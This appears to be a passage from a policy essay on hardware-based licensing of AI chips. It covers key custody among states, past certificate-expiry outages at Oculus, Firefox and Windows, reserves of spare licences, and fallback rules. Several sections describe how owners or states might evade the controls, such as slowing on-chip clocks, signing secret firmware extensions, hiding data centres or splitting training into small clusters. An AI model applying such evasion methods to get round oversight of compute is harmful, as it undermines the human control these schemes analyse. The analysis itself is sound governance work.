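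Some buyers could benefit as well. A company that US rules now exclude might accept chips with a licence check if it could get no others. Since 2007, the US Validated End User programme has let approved foreign companies that accept monitoring receive controlled goods without a separate export licence for each. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses this programme and argues that controls built into chips would be a more sophisticated tool than an embargo.

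The main drawback is that other countries would depend on US policy for equipment they had already paid for. A president could withhold licences in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that a brief shutoff of leading US AI models has increased Europe's desire for its own AI. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that export controls already work as a de facto licensing system for advanced US models, and that China is moving in the same direction. A chip licence would extend this control to a customer's own data centre.

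The question is also unsettled within the United States. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would operate the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. A law that gave the key to "the government" would still have to name an official and specify whether a court could overrule that official.

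Custody could also start with one government or a few and widen later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sketches a path that begins with US export controls and commercial demand for security, then moves to international governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among the states that produce the latest chips, which could require multiparty control or regular signed certificates. Designers would have to plan for wider custody, because if a chip has room for only one permanent key and that key belongs to the United States, a later treaty cannot add other states' keys to it.

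### Two proposals from 2026

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would let the people affected by an AI agent, a system that acts with some independence, decide how much computing power it gets. They spend credits for or against the agent, and the scheme adds up each side's support as:

support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

Here *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the individual contributions. In the paper's example, five supporters who spend four credits each produce a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, which beats a single opponent who spends 36 credits and produces 36. The result sets the allowance in a signed licence, up to a safety ceiling that the voters can't change. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms. The vote binds the agent's operator only if whoever holds the licence key signs the allowance the voters chose, so the scheme still needs a trustworthy custodian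 even though it is designed to spread power.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper with a proposal meant to avoid this problem. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus). For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make chips practical only for running existing ones. Because the limit would be part of the circuit, it would need no signing key, and no court could order a key holder to lift it.

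The chips could also be restricted to approved models, but someone would have to decide which models qualify. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of the group, mentions chips with an approved model's weights (its learned values) built into the circuitry. Approval would then happen once, before manufacture, and inspectors could concentrate on factories instead of signing keys. However, correcting a flawed model would require replacing the chip.

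### Objections and replies

Shared custody would let a few powerful states make rules for everyone's AI chips. Keys loaded at assembly would preserve those states' position for as long as the chips lasted, so a state would keep its vote even after a coup. O'Gara and colleagues warn that centralised control could obstruct legitimate business or infringe personal freedoms. Aarne and Petrie would apply the rules only to specialised AI chips and only against threats to international security, with safeguards in national law. They add that governments convinced AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that a joint system could be more transparent than separate national ones. Their argument is a good reason to prefer joint control to control by one state, but it is less persuasive to a country that is currently subject to neither.

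Smaller states could share one approver's key, which would give them a real collective veto. They would need their own voting rule, and a threshold signature would let them act as a single signer. Major states may be reluctant to offer this because each extra approver slows decisions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* identifies adoption, more than engineering, as the main obstacle to hardware governance, but argues that chipmakers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones. Chipmakers' wish to sell everywhere might help bring more states in.

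Requiring unanimity protects the approvers from each other, but they could still all agree on a rule that restricts a country with no vote. A public log would expose such a rule, and a permanent ban on discrimination would prevent it if someone could write the ban precisely enough.

A more serious danger comes from an approver that secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips. It could then veto every change and leave its rivals bound. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement. They count the value of keeping the agreement as 1, and the value of losing the resulting AI race, or of a catastrophe, as 0. If *w* is the value of winning, *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *d* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if it doesn't, the state has no reason to cheat when:

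*w* × (1 − *c*) × *d* < 1

With *w* = 1.5 and *c* = 10%, the agreement holds if *d* is below about 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the threshold falls to about 56%. A secret way around the rules, combined with a veto, could push *d* above either figure. Aarne and Petrie therefore think states would probably find it safer to use the chips only to verify compliance. If one state cheated, the others could then drop the restrictions immediately, without needing an approver's signature. The model probably understates the temptation to cheat, because it treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe that harms everyone.

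Slow agreement is especially awkward when a single signature covers both software fixes and changes to the rules, because a state could delay an urgent security patch to win a concession on something else. The approvers could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on a range for each limit and letting a smaller group choose a figure within it. Changes to the code would still need everyone's approval.

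These keys would not control chips built without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips, random inspections, and refitting some of the chips. They expect a census to find most existing chips, because a fairly small number of large companies own them. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres. A country that can make its own chips could still leave the mechanism out, and the other states would have to negotiate or retaliate.

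Older chips without the mechanism would matter less as new ones were sold. Petrie cites research showing that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip contained the mechanism, the older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after 30 months. But new hardware takes years to design, and the computing power of unrestricted chips would keep doubling every ten months until the first new ones went on sale.

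## What happens when a key is unavailable or expired

States that shared a licence key could stop chips by refusing to sign, and losing the key would have the same effect. An expired certificate can also stop chips, even if nobody has lost or stolen the key. A certificate usually has a last day of validity, after which a device may reject everything the key has approved.

A device's design determines what happens when a valid authorization is missing. Fail-closed devices stop working, and fail-open devices keep working. Certificates expired on Oculus headsets in 2018, in the Firefox browser in 2019 and on Windows PCs in 2026. The headsets and the browser turned out to be fail-closed, which their makers do not seem to have intended.

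### Headsets and add-ons that stopped working

On 7 March 2018, owners of the Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset from a Facebook subsidiary, could not start its software. An Oculus employee explained on the company's forum that a certificate had expired, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018). The certificate proved that the software came from Oculus. Without it, Windows stopped recognising a background program that the headset needs, according to PCWorld's *Oculus Rifts worldwide temporarily break due an expired certificate*. Bit-tech's *Oculus VR apologises for certificate gaffe* (2018) reported that the failure affected every customer worldwide.

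A program can keep working after the certificate used to sign it expires. Windows normally still accepts the program if its signature includes a third-party timestamp showing that the maker signed it while the certificate was valid. The Oculus failure suggests that some of the company's software lacked a usable timestamp.

The expired certificate also blocked Oculus's normal update route, which made the repair hard to deliver (Tom's Hardware's *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (2018) quotes the company's explanation). About 20 hours after first acknowledging the fault, Oculus released a patch that affected owners had to install by hand. It also gave $15 of store credit to everyone who had used a Rift since the start of February. Before the patch came out, some owners revived their headsets by setting their PC's clock back. An AI chip that took the date from its owner's server would be vulnerable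 to the same workaround.

Firefox's failure came from a certificate that its maker, Mozilla, knew was about to expire. Mozilla requires a signature on every add-on, a small program that extends the browser, because malicious add-ons had been a serious problem before 2015. It keeps a root key in an offline HSM and uses it every few years to certify an intermediate key, which certifies a temporary key for each add-on. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate and became invalid when it expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019.

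Almost all Firefox add-ons stopped working for millions of users when an intermediate signing certificate expired, even though Mozilla had already generated a replacement. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) traced the failure to different assumptions among teams. The staff who ran the signing service believed that Firefox did not check the dates on signing certificates. The browser staff had removed that check for the add-ons' own certificates after a previous outage, but may not have realised that a shared library still checked the dates on the intermediate certificate. The testers did not know they needed to test for expiry.

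Re-signing every add-on would have taken too long, and users would have had to update many of them by hand. Mozilla instead issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the expired one, so Firefox could verify the old signatures again. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), this took most of a night because an engineer had to drive to the secure site that housed the offline HSM, and the team lost an hour or two each time it issued a certificate that wasn't quite right.

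Mozilla began sending out the fix less than nine hours after it noticed the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Mozilla sent it through a system built for research studies, so the fix missed people who had opted out of those studies, as well as Android users and very old versions of Firefox. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored. Each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons only about once a day, at its own time, so the damage spread more slowly than it would have with continuous checks, and Mozilla could switch off the check on some copies before it ran.

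### Windows PCs that kept starting

Secure Boot on Windows PCs relied on a set of Microsoft certificates from 2011 that were all due to expire in 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the expiry dates as 24 June for the certificate that authorises changes to a PC's lists of permitted and blocked start-up programs, 27 June for the one for other companies' start-up programs, and 19 October for the one for Windows' own boot loader.

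PCs that have not received the replacements still start, because PC firmware generally does not compare the dates on these certificates with the clock. They also still install ordinary Windows updates, but they no longer get new protections for the start-up process, including additions to the list of blocked programs. Microsoft could sign additions with the old key only until 24 June, and a PC without the replacements accepts no other Microsoft signature on that list. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) illustrates the risk with BlackLotus, malicious software discovered in 2023 that used flawed older boot loaders to get past Secure Boot until Microsoft blocked them. If someone finds a similar flaw now, these PCs will remain exposed to it.

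Microsoft began replacing the certificates in 2024, mostly through its monthly updates. All Windows devices with Secure Boot had carried the old ones, in millions of different configurations. A Microsoft director quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) called the replacement one of the largest coordinated maintenance efforts that Windows' suppliers and users have ever undertaken. Some PCs first need new firmware from their manufacturer. Others can't take the new certificates because, according to Microsoft (2026), the manufacturer no longer supports the model or can't supply the firmware. Older versions of Windows get the replacements only if the owner has enrolled in an extended update programme. Windows Latest reports that a meaningful number of PCs were not ready when the June date passed, and Microsoft has continued the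 rollout since.

Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes unrepaired PCs as being in a "degraded security state". Their owners may never notice, because the PCs appear to work normally. Oculus's customers, by contrast, all complained within hours, and the company had a patch the next day. A fail-open design spares users that disruption but removes most of the pressure to finish the repair.

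*Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft will change the certificates behind Windows Update during 2027. PCs that miss the preparatory updates could then stop receiving security fixes altogether.

### A reserve of licences

Designers of nuclear weapons have to make the same choice. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its weapons with coded locks, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code that higher authorities control. A thief or a rogue officer therefore can't use the weapon, but neither can a loyal commander who has lost contact with those authorities. Britain lets the crews of its missile submarines fire without a code from ashore, so that an enemy could not disarm them by destroying London. To prevent unauthorised use, it relies on the discipline of the officers, several of whom have to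 act together. A chip regulator can't rely on owners in this way, because the purpose of the licence is to restrain them.

A fail-closed chip can keep working through an outage for as long as it has licences in reserve. Petrie's example licence of 10¹⁵ clock cycles lasts about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. He suggests that a chip could store several, so that its work need not stop each time one runs out. If the regulator stops signing when each chip has *s* unused licences of length *L*, and the chips are at evenly spread points in their current licences, the first chips will stop after *s* × *L* and the last after (*s* + 1) × *L*.

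| Unused licences per chip | First chips stop | Half have stopped | Last chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediately | 3.9 days | 7.7 days |
| 1 | 7.7 days | 11.6 days | 15.4 days |
| 10 | 77 days | 81 days | 85 days |

One spare licence would have kept a chip running through an outage as long as Oculus's, or through the four-day delay that a jammed safe caused to ICANN's ceremony in 2020. It would not have lasted through the 43-day US government shutdown of October and November 2025. If a federal licensing office had stopped work throughout the shutdown, every chip with one spare licence would have been idle by day 16. Each chip would have needed six spares to keep running.

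These figures apply only if nobody restarts the chips. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power, because it has no secure place to save the count. If an operator restarted a chip every day, ten spare licences would last ten days instead of 77. A regional power cut during an outage would use up one licence on every chip it affected.

The reserve that protects owners from an outage also delays a deliberate halt. A regulator can't avoid this delay by sending a stop command, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the message. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore concludes that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to stop the chip. A deliberate halt and an outage have the same effect on the chip, because it receives no new licence in either case.

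Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. Together they can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If the regulator stops issuing licences on the day the run begins and each chip has one spare licence, the chips will complete about 40% of the run before the last one stops. With ten spare licences each, they could complete that run and a second one of the same size. A regulator that wants to be able to stop such a run should therefore keep the reserve of licences well below 29 days, even though that reserve would not cover a 43-day shutdown.

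Shorter licences reduce this conflict. A chip with one spare 7.7-day licence is certain to keep running through a 7.7-day outage, but the regulator may need 15.4 days to halt it. With eight spare one-day licences, the chip would keep running for eight days and the regulator could halt it within nine. Shorter licences also require more signing and record-keeping. For a million chips, the regulator would have to sign a million licences a day instead of about 130,000. Over five years, each chip would have to record more than 1,800 used licences instead of 237, and might not have enough spare fuses.

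Frequent licence renewals also make more work for operators, particularly at air-gapped sites. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, which an operator could use to bring in new licences without creating a way for secrets to leave.

Owners could also save up licences secretly by leaving chips idle. The regulator could use attestation to check that chips have used their old licences, and could also require each chip to contain a clock that keeps calendar time. O'Gara and colleagues explain that licences could then carry a date after which nobody could activate them, making old stock unusable. But an owner might try to slow the clock by changing the chip's temperature or power supply, so the clock would need sensors to detect interference and a protective response to it.

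Licences that expire on a calendar date also cause problems for honest owners. If a chip spends two months in a warehouse or repair shop, its licences may expire before anyone switches it on. It would then need a new licence before it could do any work, and it could not get one during an outage.

### Rules that expire

A licence can also make owners install new firmware. *Technical Options* proposes that each licence state the oldest firmware version it will work with. An owner who dislikes a new rule can then put off the update only until the current licence expires, so three-month licences would limit the delay to three months.

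In Aarne and Petrie's 2025 proposal, each firmware update expires after perhaps three months, measured by a clock on the device. If the owner has not installed a newer update by then, the device locks. They suggest about one month for the earliest versions, when bugs are most likely, and longer periods once the firmware is stable. The approvers could shorten the period again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

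The deadline lets any approver threaten the others. If one refuses to sign a new update, every device locks when the current version expires, so an approver could demand trade concessions in return for its signature. The threat would be even more dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because it could let everyone else's chips lock while its own kept working.

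Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller group extend the life of the current update. In the simplest version, one approver's signature is enough. If the approvers disagree about new rules, any one of them can keep the existing rules in force while negotiations continue, so no single approver can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

However, an approver that can extend old rules can also use that power to evade new ones. Suppose the approvers discover a danger and all sign a stricter update, but one state also secretly signs an extension of the previous version and loads it in some of its own data centres. Those devices cannot detect that a newer update exists, so they keep applying the old rules while the state's rivals have installed the stricter ones.

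Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder but brings back the hostage problem. If any *e* of *n* approvers can extend an update, a secret extension takes *e* conspirators, and a group that wants to block all extensions needs *n* − *e* + 1 members. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With three states as approvers and a threshold of two, any two could secretly keep the old rules, or refuse to sign until the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a little of this leverage, since a group of states could use it to insist on stronger safety measures or a fairer division of AI's benefits.

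Attestation would let a state check which version its rivals' chips were running. Rollback protection would prevent a chip from installing the new rules for an inspection and then returning to the old ones. But a state could claim to have lost some chips in transit and run the old version on them in a secret data centre.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a tamper-proof processor like those in the chips. The processor would number or timestamp everything it signed and refuse to sign two versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research. A public log would be another defence. If devices accepted an extension only with proof that it was in the log, an approver could still sign one alone, but the others would see it.

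With a three-month lifetime, an owner could install the old version the day before a stricter one came out and keep using it for almost 90 days, even without cheating. In that time, the developer with 100,000 chips could carry out about 3 × 10²⁶ operations under the old rules. The approvers can't shorten the life of a version that is already running, so for an urgent change they would need to have set shorter lifetimes in advance.

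Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the veto as it is, because AI development could affect all of humanity and it might be reasonable to let it continue only while every major power agrees. They think this would be easier to accept if the veto covered only the chips used for research and development, and other chips could keep running existing models under more limited rules.

### A restrictive fallback

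The proposal calls those limited rules a baseline ruleset. When a device's licence or update expires, the device falls back to these rules, which permit only work thought to be safe, instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because the authority that issues licences could never take the permitted uses away. States might also worry less about being outvoted, and a lapse in the rules would cause much less damage, so the power to extend old updates might become unnecessary. Major powers would probably still object to a system that could exclude them from advanced AI research indefinitely.

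The simplest fallback is to slow the chip down. In RAND's version of licensing, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance. At that speed, the 100,000 chips would take almost eight years to complete the run of 10²⁶ operations. The same limit would make the chips nearly useless to a hospital that needed a scan read within minutes.

A fallback could instead permit some kinds of use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes two options. The chip could run anything in a small cluster, on the reasoning that bad actors can always get a few unrestricted chips elsewhere. Or it could run workloads the authorities had signed as safe, such as a well-tested model with specified safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Most chips that only run existing models might then never need a licence.

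The main technical difficulty is that nobody can reliably repair a faulty fallback. Normal rules can carry an expiry date, which forces owners to replace a faulty version. The fallback applies once everything else has expired, and if it expired too, the chip would lock. An owner who found a loophole in it could let the licence lapse, refuse all later updates and exploit the loophole for the life of the chip. Cooperative owners would install a corrected fallback, but they are not the ones who would abuse the old one. The designers would therefore have to get the fallback right before the first chip left the factory.

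A cluster limit is harder to check than it sounds. The chip has to confirm how many others it is connected to, and that the cluster can send data to the outside world only slowly. Otherwise an owner could link a thousand small clusters into a large one. Even these checks might not be enough, because a developer can train several smaller models on different kinds of input, each in a cluster that stays within the limit, and combine them later into one system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that splitting a system this way would make it less capable, so lower limits could compensate, but nobody can lower a fallback limit afterwards.

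It is also hard to decide how much the fallback should allow, because an owner loses little by ignoring the regulator if it allows too much, and it is no better than a lockdown if it allows too little. Approvals of signed workloads would also be permanent. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be too challenging for the earliest devices, but think designers could perhaps add one later.

### Who bears the harm

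A regulator can fail to renew a licence by accident or on purpose, and the default determines who suffers in each case.

| If no licence arrives, the chip | After an accidental outage | After a deliberate halt |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Hospitals, cloud customers and chip owners lose service | The halt works, but the same customers lose service |
| Keeps running | Customers notice nothing, and the rules lapse | The people the regulator wants to protect remain at risk if owners ignore the halt |
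| Falls back to limited rules | Approved and small-scale work continues, and large training runs stop | The halt works on everything except what the fallback permits |

A hospital that rents chips to read scans has no part in a dispute between its cloud provider and a regulator, and probably no say in how many licences the provider keeps. If the chips stop, its patients have to wait for their results. Oculus could compensate its customers with $15 each, but a delayed diagnosis is much harder to put right. The people a halt would protect are even further removed from the decision, since they may live in another country and not know that anyone is training a dangerous system.

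How these harms compare depends on how often each situation arises. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an outage that outlasts the reserve, and *b* the chance that the regulator needs a halt which owners would defy if their chips let them. Stopping is the better default when:

*b* × (harm from a defied halt) > *a* × (harm from a shutdown)

With *a* at 5% and *b* at 0.5%, a defied halt would have to do more than ten times as much harm as a shutdown to justify the risk. People who expect AI catastrophes will think it easily would, while people who see the hazards as speculative will disagree. Both sides can agree on reducing *a*, for example by giving the regulator a second signing site. They can also agree that *b* excludes halts that owners would obey anyway, which might be most of them, since large cloud companies rarely defy court orders.

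The default also affects who has a reason to attack the regulator. If chips stop without licences, an extortion group could threaten a whole industry by disabling the licensing office, and a hostile state could do the same in a war. If chips keep running, a developer that wants to escape the rules has a motive to attack, but it can simply refuse to load the next licence. A fail-open check therefore gives a regulator information about cooperative owners but little power over the others. Congress has not had to choose between these defaults, because the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

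A regulator could allow ten spare licences for chips in small clusters and only one for chips in very large ones. Stopping a training run usually does little harm to anyone but the developer, which can save its progress and resume later, whereas stopping a hospital's system does harm immediately. A hospital with 64 chips and ten spare licences could carry out about 1.7 × 10²³ operations during a halt, roughly 1/600 of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. This works only if the regulator can prevent those chips from joining a larger cluster, so they would need either the same check on cluster size as the fallback or regular inspections.
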